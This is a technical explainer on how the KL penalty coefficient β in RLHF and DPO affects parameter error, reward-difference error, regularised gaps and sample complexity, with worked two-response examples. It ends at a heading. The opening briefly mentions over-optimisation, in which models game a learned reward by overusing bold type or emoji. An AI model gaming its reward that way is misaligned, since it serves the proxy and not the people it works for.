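# How the KL penalty coefficient affects gradients and estimation error in preference learning

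## The KL-penalised objective and four meanings of error

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

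Those scores are at best a proxy for what people want, and optimising a proxy hard exposes its flaws. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions models that produce far too much bold type or emoji because the learned reward happens to be higher for responses that contain them. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

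Rewards are harder to exploit when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, and many developers now leave out the KL penalty in these cases. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained without it. β still matters when rewards are learned from human comparisons, but theorists disagree about how it affects error, partly because they use "error" for at least four different quantities.

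### The objective and its solution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. This distribution, π(y|x), is the policy. The KL penalty measures how far the policy is from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the starting model and has usually been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Each data point consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

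To get from such labels to a number that training can maximise, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. This fixes the unit of reward but not the zero, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability. Comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the model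 as a local approximation, since real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue and disagreement about values.

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference, for one prompt, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The average runs over the policy's own responses, so the cost is high when the policy often produces something that the reference would almost never produce. The objective is expected reward minus β times this quantity, averaged over prompts:

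$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\big].$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Fix a prompt and define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

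Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this into the objective in place of r. The terms in π_ref cancel, and for that prompt the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. So the optimum is π\*, which is the reference policy reweighted toward responses with high reward. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does π\*, whatever the reward.

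An example with one prompt and two responses shows how strongly β affects the optimal policy. If the reference policy picks each response half the time and the true reward difference is 1, the optimal policy picks the better response with probability σ(1/β). This probability is 0.99995 at β = 0.1, 0.731 at β = 1, and 0.525 at β = 10. People prefer the better response 73.1% of the time regardless of β, so the optimal policy matches their preference rate only at β = 1.

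The optimal policy depends on the reward only through r/β. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the policy unchanged, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the reward is also given.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

The formula for π\* cannot be used directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for text. Two training methods avoid computing this sum.

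RLHF fits a reward model first, by minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is logistic regression on reward differences (φ stands for the reward model's parameters). A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then samples responses from the current policy, scores each one by the learned reward minus β log(π/π_ref), and adjusts the policy to raise the average score. In this pipeline β does not appear until the second stage. The reward model and its mistakes are already there when someone chooses it.

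Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. It uses the solution backwards. If π\* is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), then the reward must be

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the awkward one, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one and β log Z(x) drops out. This is the freedom to shift all rewards for a prompt, put to use. What remains is β times the margin

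$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)},$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the policy in training. Substituting βΔ for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

Every term in the DPO loss is computed from log-probabilities that the two models supply, so DPO needs neither sampling nor Z(x). The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward. The margin measures how far the policy's preference for y_w over y_l has moved from the reference, so a preference for y_w that the policy already had at the start does not add to it.

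In DPO, β appears in the loss that fits the data and scales that loss's gradient, so it can affect training as well as which policy is optimal. But if the policy is flexible enough and training reaches the minimum, β does not change the estimated reward difference. Suppose 100 people compare the two responses in the example. The Bradley–Terry model predicts about 73 votes for the better one, but only 69 people choose it, a shortfall well within chance. A reward model fitted to these votes estimates the reward difference as log(69/31), or about 0.8, instead of the true value of 1. DPO's loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.69, so the margin Δ is about 0.8/β, and the implicit reward difference βΔ is also about 0.8 for any β.

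### Notation

Throughout, β multiplies the KL penalty, so a larger β pulls the policy more strongly toward the reference. Much of the theory uses the inverse. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), for instance, multiplies the penalty by 1/η and has an optimal policy proportional to π_ref exp(ηr), so η = 1/β. Zhao and colleagues also use η, which they call the "KL-regularization coefficient", although a larger η weakens the penalty in their formulas. A sample size proportional to η is therefore inversely proportional to β.

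The word "temperature" is similarly ambiguous. In the formula for the optimal policy, β is a temperature, so raising it flattens the reweighting. In the DPO loss, β is an inverse temperature, as Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. Raising it there makes the preference probability change more sharply with the margin.

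In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) separates the KL penalty coefficient, λ, from the noise scale of the preference labels, s. The standard derivation merges the two. He assumes that people respond to the reward difference divided by s, which makes the coefficient in the DPO loss λ/s. This equals the KL coefficient only when s = 1, which is the usual convention and the one used here.

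### Four errors

Parameter error is the distance between the fitted policy's parameters and those of π\*. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bounds this distance first and derives its other guarantees from it. The paper restricts the parameters to sum to zero, because without some restriction several parameter settings would fit the same preferences equally well. It uses "implicit reward" for the log-ratio without the factor β, so a difference of its implicit rewards is the margin Δ.

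Reward-difference error is how far the estimated difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is from the true difference. The reward can be explicit or implicit. This error does not directly measure the policy's behaviour.

The regularised gap, J(π\*) − J(π̂), is how far the fitted policy π̂ falls short of the best achievable value of reward minus penalty. Zhao and colleagues measure success by this gap. The rewritten objective above shows that the gap is exactly β times KL(π̂‖π\*), averaged over prompts.

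The reward gap compares only true expected reward, without the penalty, so its definition must specify a comparison policy. Chowdhury and colleagues use π\*, but one could also use a policy that always gives the best response. The choice matters because the penalty keeps π\* from maximising reward. If fitting overestimates the reward difference, the fitted policy can earn more true reward than π\*. The reward gap relative to π\* is then negative, while the regularised gap stays positive.

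The policy's single parameter can be its log-odds of picking the better response, which equals the margin because the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. Its true value is 1/β, and the value fitted to the 69 votes out of 100 is 0.8/β.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal probability of the better response | 0.99995 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| Fitted probability of the better response | 0.99966 | 0.690 | 0.520 |
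| Parameter error | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Reward-difference error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Regularised gap | 0.00004 | 0.0042 | 0.0005 |
| Reward gap to the optimal regularised policy | 0.0003 | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| Reward gap to always picking the better response | 0.0003 | 0.310 | 0.480 |

For a fixed set of votes and a fixed error in the estimated reward, the measures of error change with β in four different ways. Parameter error falls as β rises, because the policy's log-odds are the reward difference divided by β, so the error in the reward difference is divided by β too. Reward-difference error does not change. The regularised gap and the reward gap to π\* are both largest at intermediate values of β. At β = 0.1, the learned policy and π\* almost always choose the better response, so even a large error in log-odds hardly changes their choices, and at β = 10 both are close to an even split. The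 gap to always picking the better response grows with β, and most of it does not come from estimation error. At β = 10, even the optimal policy under the true reward chooses the worse response 47.5% of the time.

These patterns also depend on the size of the mistake. If the estimated reward difference were −0.2, the fitted reward would rank the responses in the wrong order, and a weak penalty would do the most harm. The fitted policy would fall short of π\* in true reward by 0.88 at β = 0.1, 0.28 at β = 1 and 0.03 at β = 10. A worst-case bound and an average over typical samples can therefore change in opposite directions as β increases, even when both concern the same gap.

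The errors also diverge because changing β changes the target as well as the estimate. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that a strong enough penalty brings the optimal policy so close to the reference that the reference alone may be accurate enough, with no data at all. In the two-response example, the untrained reference has a regularised gap of 0.43 at β = 0.1, 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.012 at β = 10. If a gap of 0.05 is acceptable, no comparisons are needed at β = 10, even though the policy has learned nothing about which response is better.

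With only two responses, the data contain everything that the policy can produce. Real models can drift toward responses that no one has compared, where the learned reward is a guess. In theoretical work, coverage means how well the responses in the data represent those that the trained policy will produce. A small β lets the policy move further from the reference policy, so the reward-difference error on its own responses can grow even if the error on the training pairs stays the same. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) cites theoretical results on both sides of the dispute over whether the KL penalty can make up for poor coverage.

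Published work describes β's effect in four ways. The first is that estimation error grows when β is very small or very large, so the best value lies in between. The second is that with a larger β, fewer comparisons are needed to bring a policy within a given gap of the optimum, measured on the regularised objective. The third is that β limits the damage from errors in the learned reward, and so the risk of over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising. The fourth, specific to DPO, is that β acts largely as a step size because it multiplies the gradient.

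## The view that estimation error grows at both extremes of β

The first view comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who wanted DPO to learn from preference labels that are sometimes wrong. Their main theorem also covers clean labels and provided the first error bound for DPO. Two factors in the bound depend on β, and as β increases, one grows while the other shrinks.

### Policies, labels and the robust loss

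The theorem applies to policies that give each response a score f and choose it with probability proportional to exp(f). It is simplest for log-linear policies, whose score is a weighted sum of d known features, f(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y). A language model is log-linear in this sense if training changes only its last layer.

The parameter vector θ has length at most B, so if every feature vector has length at most L, every score is at most α₀ = LB in absolute value. The margin Δ combines four scores, two from the trained policy and two from the reference, so it lies between −4α₀ and 4α₀.

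The reference policy generates both responses to each prompt, and a person's preference between them follows the Bradley–Terry model. Each label then flips with probability ε, which is below one half and does not depend on the prompt or the responses. The theorem assumes a known ε. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

Ordinary DPO fits flipped labels as if they were correct. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that DPO's optimum then reproduces the preference rate in the noisy labels, which is closer to one half than the true rate. In the two-response example, flipping 40% of the labels lowers the recorded preference for the better response from 73.1% to 54.6%, and the reward difference that DPO fits falls from 1 to 0.19. Collecting more equally noisy labels does not remove this bias.

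Chowdhury and colleagues remove it by changing the loss. Let ℓ(y_w, y_l) be the DPO loss when the label favours y_w, and ℓ(y_l, y_w) the loss for the opposite label. Their robust loss is

$$\hat\ell_\varepsilon(y_w,y_l)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flip, this loss equals the DPO loss on the clean label. The contributions from the reversed label cancel, and the clean loss keeps a coefficient of ((1−ε)² − ε²)/(1−2ε), which is 1. But the correction adds noise. At ε = 0.4, the loss for the recorded label has weight 3 and the loss for the reversed label has weight −2, so each training example has a larger and more erratic effect. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the labels are pure noise.

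### The bound and its proof

Chowdhury and colleagues measure parameter error with a weighting that depends on the features in the data. For log-linear policies, this weighted error is the root-mean-square error in the margin over the n training pairs. If those pairs vary along every feature direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{4\beta\alpha_0}+e^{-4\beta\alpha_0}}.$$

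Here θ̂ is the fitted parameter vector, θ\* is that of the optimal regularised policy, Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences, and C is a constant. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range of βΔ. Apart from the confidence term, the error is of order 1/(γβ(1−2ε)) times √(d/n). For neural networks whose scores are not linear in the parameters, the theorem adds a term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows.

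The proof compares the noise in the loss's gradient with the loss's curvature. With unlimited data, the gradient would be zero at θ\*. With n comparisons, the gradient at θ\* is an average of n random terms, each with mean zero and multiplied by β, so its size is at most of order β√(d/n). This noise moves the minimum of the loss away from θ\*. The minimum moves further when the curvature is smaller, because θ must then change more to bring the gradient back to zero.

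Differentiating the loss twice brings out β² and the slope of the logistic function at each pair. Chowdhury and colleagues replace every slope by γ, the smallest possible, and find a curvature of at least γβ²(1−2ε). (They drop the constant denominator of the robust loss here, which does not move its minimum.) Dividing the gradient noise by the curvature gives

$$\frac{\beta\sqrt{d/n}}{\gamma\beta^2(1-2\varepsilon)}=\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

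One factor of β cancels and the other stays in the denominator. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) gives an independent proof for clean labels, with explicit constants and the same dependence on β.

### Why both extremes look bad

The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with β because it contains exp(4βα₀). Chowdhury and colleagues summarise the combined effect as a factor of order exp(β)/β. They say that learning fails at β = 0 and as β goes to infinity, and conclude that β needs careful tuning.

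Their summary leaves out α₀, which affects where the minimum lies. The function exp(β)/β is smallest at β = 1, but the full expression 1/(γβ) is smallest at about β = 0.39/α₀. The table uses α₀ = 1. Its last column gives the number of comparisons, n, that the bound requires for a given parameter error, relative to the number at the best β. That number grows with the square of 1/(γβ) because the error falls as 1/√n.

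| β | 1/γ | 1/(γβ) | Comparisons required, relative to the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 42 | 5.4 |
| 0.39 | 7.0 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 10 |
| 2 | 2,980 | 1,490 | 7,000 |

Estimation error grows at both extremes because the labels depend on the policy only through the predicted preference rate, σ(βΔ), and different margins Δ can give nearly the same rate. At β = 0.1, margins of 1 and 2 predict that 52.5% and 55.0% of people will prefer the better response, and it takes many votes to tell these rates apart. At β = 2, margins of 3 and 4 predict 99.75% and 99.97%, which a modest sample also cannot distinguish because nearly every vote goes the same way.

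This argument keeps the range of margins fixed as β changes, so a larger β also means larger differences in true reward. It does not show whether the exponential factor would remain if the true reward were fixed instead. The table also doesn't support 0.39 as a default, because doubling α₀ halves the best β, and nobody knows a tight α₀ for a real language model.

### A worst-case bound

The numbers 18, 57 and 1,490 are factors in an upper bound on the error, not measured errors. The bound is loose because the proof treats every pair as having the smallest possible slope, γ. With β = 1 and α₀ = 1, γ is 0.018. In the two-response example, the slope at the true reward difference is 0.197, about eleven times as large.

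Suppose that 100 people compare the two responses at β = 1, and that the policy has one parameter. With its constants included, the bound from Xu and colleagues limits the error in the margin to about 45 at 95% confidence. The margins of any two policies in the class differ by at most 4, so the bound rules out none of them, while the actual standard error is about 0.23. The bound starts to rule out policies after roughly 13,000 comparisons at β = 1 and roughly 9 million at β = 2.

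The exponential factor could be inherent to learning from preferences or a product of the proof. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, note that 1/γ appears in nearly all existing bounds for RLHF and attribute it to the non-linearity of the Bradley–Terry model. More recent work has weakened that explanation. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, study a learner that chooses which pairs to compare as it learns. Its total shortfall in reward depends mainly on the slope of the logistic function near the best option, where comparisons are close and the slope is large. The worst-case slope affects only a term that matters less as comparisons accumulate.

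DPO usually works with a fixed dataset, so it cannot select close comparisons in this way. If the dataset consists of lopsided pairs, the small slope does increase estimation error. But if most pairs are close, a bound based on the most lopsided pair that the policy class allows can greatly overstate the error.

### From parameter error to reward and sample size

A wrong parameter matters only if it makes the policy's responses worse. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore bound the reward gap to π\* as well. For log-linear policies it is at most

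$$r_{\max}\sqrt{\kappa/2}\;\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I},$$

where r_max is the largest possible reward and λ is a small number that stabilises the covariance matrix. The reasoning is that two policies cannot differ much in expected reward if they give similar probabilities to every response, and that log-linear policies with similar parameters do give similar probabilities.

The factor κ measures coverage. It compares the greatest variation in features that any policy in the class could produce with the least variation in any direction among the reference policy's responses. If some feature never varies across those responses, κ is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Even with good coverage, κ can be about as large as d.

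With enough variation in the training pairs, a reward gap of at most G requires, up to constants,

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,d}{G^2\,\gamma^2\beta^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

So flips multiply the required number of comparisons by 1/(1−2ε)². *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, which would require 1.2 to 2.8 times as many comparisons. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found 20% to 40% noise, and at 40% the multiplier is 25.

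When the training pairs do not vary enough, Chowdhury and colleagues can show only that the reward gap shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Zhou and colleagues analyse the same method for log-linear policies and improve the rate to n^(−1/2), so halving the gap takes four times as much data.

Zhou and colleagues also treat β differently. Chowdhury and colleagues treat r_max as a constant, but the theorem's assumptions tie the scale of reward to β, because a reward difference is β times a bounded margin. Zhou and colleagues use this link, so the 1/β in the parameter error cancels against the β in the reward scale. In the main part of their bound, β appears only through 1/γ, which falls steadily towards 4 as β approaches zero. A small β still makes the parameters hard to estimate, but in a bounded policy class it also makes reward differences small, so mistakes lose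 less reward. The argument that a small β increases error is therefore much weaker for the reward gap than for parameter error.

### The experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the robust loss on IMDb film reviews. They gave GPT-2-large, a small language model already fine-tuned on such reviews, the first 20 tokens of a review and had it write four continuations. A sentiment classifier's score served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them after flipping each label with probability 0.4.

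After 1,000 training steps, policies trained with the robust loss had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88, after dropping to 0.72 at step 400. A "conservative" variant, which averages the losses for the two possible labels instead of subtracting one from the other, reached 0.83. When a separate reward model was trained and then used for PPO, the correction raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

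This is good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions about flips hold, but the task is easy because the preferred review always had the higher score before the artificial flips. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would often prefer the lower-scoring review when the two scores are close, and the policy would have to learn from that disagreement too.

Results on real preferences were more modest. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, where the flip rate is unknown, ε = 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the robust loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO. Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller test on synthetic financial questions with about 38% of labels flipped. The robust loss won 65.8% of comparisons against the starting model and DPO won 60.4%, but results varied by several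 points between random seeds.

Real labelling errors may also depend on the responses themselves. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as a function of the pair's content, which breaks the assumption behind the robust loss. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), flips that depended on skewed features turned DPO's estimated parameters in the wrong direction, and at a flip rate of 40% none of the methods recovered the right direction.

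Chowdhury and colleagues did not test the claim about β experimentally. They list β = 0.1 for DPO and its robust and conservative variants, and they report no runs with another value. Their results support the robust loss, but only the theorem supports the U-shaped curve.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) varied β on the IMDb task, also with GPT-2-large. With 40% of labels flipped, lowering β did not restore DPO's clean-label performance. This is consistent with the bias that Liang and colleagues derived, which shifts the learned preference rate at every β. But Wu and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence and did not measure parameter error, so their experiment cannot show whether that error is smallest at an intermediate β.

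## The view that a larger β lets a policy be learned from fewer comparisons

Chowdhury and colleagues bounded how far the fitted parameters lie from the correct ones. Other researchers have studied how many comparisons a learner needs to bring the regularised gap, the shortfall in reward minus penalty, down to a small target ε. By standard arguments, this number grows as 1/ε², so halving the gap takes four times as much data. With a KL penalty, it can instead grow as 1/(βε), in which case halving the gap takes only twice as much data and a larger β reduces the number of comparisons needed.

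### Why the penalty squares the error

As the rewritten objective showed, the regularised gap is exactly β times KL(π̂‖π\*), averaged over prompts. Let f(x,y) be the learned reward minus the true reward. Both policies reweight the same reference, so the fitted policy is the optimal policy reweighted by exp(f/β). Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for one prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[f]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{f/\beta}\big].$$

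Now suppose that f is small compared with β, and expand both terms. Each begins with the average of f under π\*, divided by β, and these cancel. The next terms are Var(f)/β² and Var(f)/(2β²), where the variance is over responses drawn from π\*. Multiplying their difference by β gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(f)}{2\beta}.$$

The gap depends on the variance of f because an error that raises the reward of every response equally does no harm. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves a version without an approximation. If f varies by no more than β across responses, the gap is at most three quarters of the variance of f divided by β, where the variance is now taken over the fitted policy's responses.

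In the two-response example with 69 votes out of 100, the estimated reward difference is off by 0.2. The approximate formula gives a gap of 0.0039 at β = 1 and 0.0005 at β = 10, compared with exact values of 0.0042 and 0.0005. At β = 0.1, where the error is twice as large as β, the formula underestimates the gap by a factor of about four.

The error enters as a square because π\* maximises a smooth objective. The slope at the maximum is zero, so a small step away from it lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the step. Without the penalty, the best policy always picks the response with the highest reward, and a slight error in the estimated rewards can switch the choice to another response. The loss is then the whole reward difference between the two responses, which can be as large as the estimation error.

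With n comparisons, the error in an estimated reward difference is typically of order 1/√n. Reducing a loss proportional to the error to ε therefore takes about 1/ε² comparisons. A loss proportional to the squared error divided by β is of order 1/(βn), so reducing it to ε takes about 1/(βε) comparisons.

Only the regularised gap scales with the square of the error. True reward without the KL penalty is not at its maximum at π\*, so a small error changes it in proportion to the error. If four times as many votes halved the error, the regularised gap would fall to about a quarter of its size and the reward gap to about half.

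### When the fast rate applies

Suppose the data leave open which of two responses is better, and the difference in reward is 0.1 either way. People would choose the first response 52.5% of the time in one case and 47.5% in the other. With 100 votes, the majority would favour the worse response about 27% of the time. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, a learner that cannot tell the two cases apart can best protect itself by also choosing each half the time. Liu calculates the loss for a reward difference of g in either direction. In this setting it is

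$$\beta\log\cosh\!\Big(\frac{g}{2\beta}\Big),$$

which is about g²/(8β) when g is much smaller than β, and about g/2 when g is much larger. For g = 0.1, the loss is 0.00125 at β = 1, 0.012 at β = 0.1, 0.043 at β = 0.01, and 0.05 with no penalty.

The loss becomes quadratic only once the error in the reward has fallen below β, and by then the gap is of order β or less. If the target ε is larger than β, the policy reaches it before the quadratic regime begins, and the slow rate of 1/ε² applies. If ε is smaller than β, the fast rate of 1/(εβ) applies. Both rates equal 1/(ε max(ε, β)), which the table evaluates without constants.

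| Target gap ε | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 saves nothing at a target of 0.1, but it cuts the requirement tenfold at a target of 0.001.

### Preference data and coverage

Zhao and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for preference learning. Earlier analyses had included the KL penalty in the objective but still gave a sample complexity of order 1/ε². Those analyses compared the learned and true rewards under each policy and used the fact that the fitted policy maximises the learned objective. This argument gives a bound that is linear in the reward error and ignores the curvature that the penalty adds.

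Their lower bound applies to any algorithm. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, some preference-learning problem requires at least on the order of

$$\min\Big(\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\log N$$

comparisons. Here N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function in the learner's class, so log N measures how rich the class is. They prove the same bound for numerical ratings.

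To reach the fast rate, they propose collecting comparisons in two stages. The learner first compares responses from the reference policy, fits a reward model, and forms the policy that is optimal for it. It then samples new pairs from this intermediate policy, collects labels for them, and fits the reward again to all the data. Up to constants, the two stages need

$$m\approx\frac{D^2e^B\log N}{\beta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\approx\frac{e^B\log N}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

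comparisons, where B bounds the reward. D² measures coverage. It is the largest possible squared disagreement between two reward functions on any single response, relative to their average squared disagreement on the reference policy's responses. Since comparisons reveal only differences, the definition ignores any shift that is the same for every response to a prompt.

The first stage brings the reward error below β on every response. The intermediate policy then gives each response a probability within a constant factor of its probability under the optimal policy, so the second batch contains the kinds of response that the final policy will produce. Poor coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons needed instead of multiplying it, but the added number can be large. The second stage needs most of the comparisons only when ε is below about β/D². With D² = 100 and β = 0.1, the fast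 rate determines the total only when ε is below about 0.001.

Zhao and colleagues also analyse coverage measured as the largest ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. With this measure, the requirement of 1/(βε) comparisons is multiplied by the coverage. They leave open whether coverage could be an added term instead.

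The factor e^B has the same source as the exponential factor in the bound by Chowdhury and colleagues. But here the range of rewards is fixed instead of the range of margins, so the factor does not depend on β. It can still be large, about 148 for B = 5.

These guarantees assume that the true reward is in the learner's class and that the learner can compute the optimal policy for any reward function. Zhao and colleagues note that developers can clip a reward model's output to keep it below B, whereas DPO has no built-in limit on its implicit reward. The fast rate therefore does not automatically carry over to DPO.

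The paper reports a small synthetic experiment with five responses per prompt, a uniform reference policy and ten repetitions. Two-stage sampling gave a much smaller regularised gap than the same number of comparisons sampled from the reference policy alone, and the gap depended strongly on β. The result for two-stage sampling supports the paper's account of coverage. The result for β is weaker evidence, because β is part of the gap's definition, so changing β can shrink the gap even when the reward estimates are no more accurate.

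### Fixed datasets and repeated choices

Developers often have a fixed dataset and cannot return for a second batch. For this case, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* establishes nearly exact rates. A bandit problem is one in which the learner chooses a response, sees a noisy reward, and faces no later consequences. With S prompts, A possible responses to each and n ratings of the reference policy's responses, the achievable gap is about

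$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n}\;\text{ when }\;\beta\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\;\text{ otherwise.}$$

C is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability of a response to the reference policy's probability of the same response. The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors at every β.

The algorithm averages the ratings for each response and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for responses with few ratings. It then uses these lowered estimates to reweight the reference policy. Because this prevents the policy from favouring a response due to one or two ratings that were high by chance, the data only need to cover the optimal policy, not every policy the learner might have considered. The paper lists an earlier method for preference data that reaches the fast rate without subtracting such an allowance, but its bound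 has an extra factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

A larger β also improves coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most exp(1/β), because the optimal policy cannot raise any response's probability by more than this factor. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference and C approaches 1. The bound on the gap therefore falls because β is in its denominator and because the data cover the optimal policy better.

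Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that chooses responses one at a time and learns from each result. They measure regret, the sum of the regularised gaps over T rounds. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses it has rarely tried, so that it keeps exploring them, which is the opposite of what the cautious method for fixed datasets does.

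With A possible responses, the regret over T rounds is about A log²T/β when β is above √(A/T), and about √(AT) when it is below. The lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. Regret is the sum of the gaps in each round, so it grows logarithmically with T if the gap in round t falls as 1/(βt), and as √T if the gap falls as 1/√t.

Their simulations used four responses (A = 4), a uniform reference policy, a million rounds, and β equal to 0.2, 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and zero. For each β, they tried many reward differences and recorded the highest regret. After about the first hundred rounds, regret with no penalty grew as the square root of the number of rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed over time, more so at larger β. In theory, the change to slower growth should come at around A/β² rounds, which is 100 rounds for β = 0.2, 40,000 for β = 0.01 and the full million for β = 0.002. The curves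 change gradually, in an order consistent with these predictions.

The benefit extends to penalties other than KL divergence. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves fast regret rates for any strongly convex regulariser, meaning a penalty whose curvature stays above some positive level. Its preference model is more general than Bradley–Terry, but the proof requires sufficiently varied features.

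### Problems with many steps

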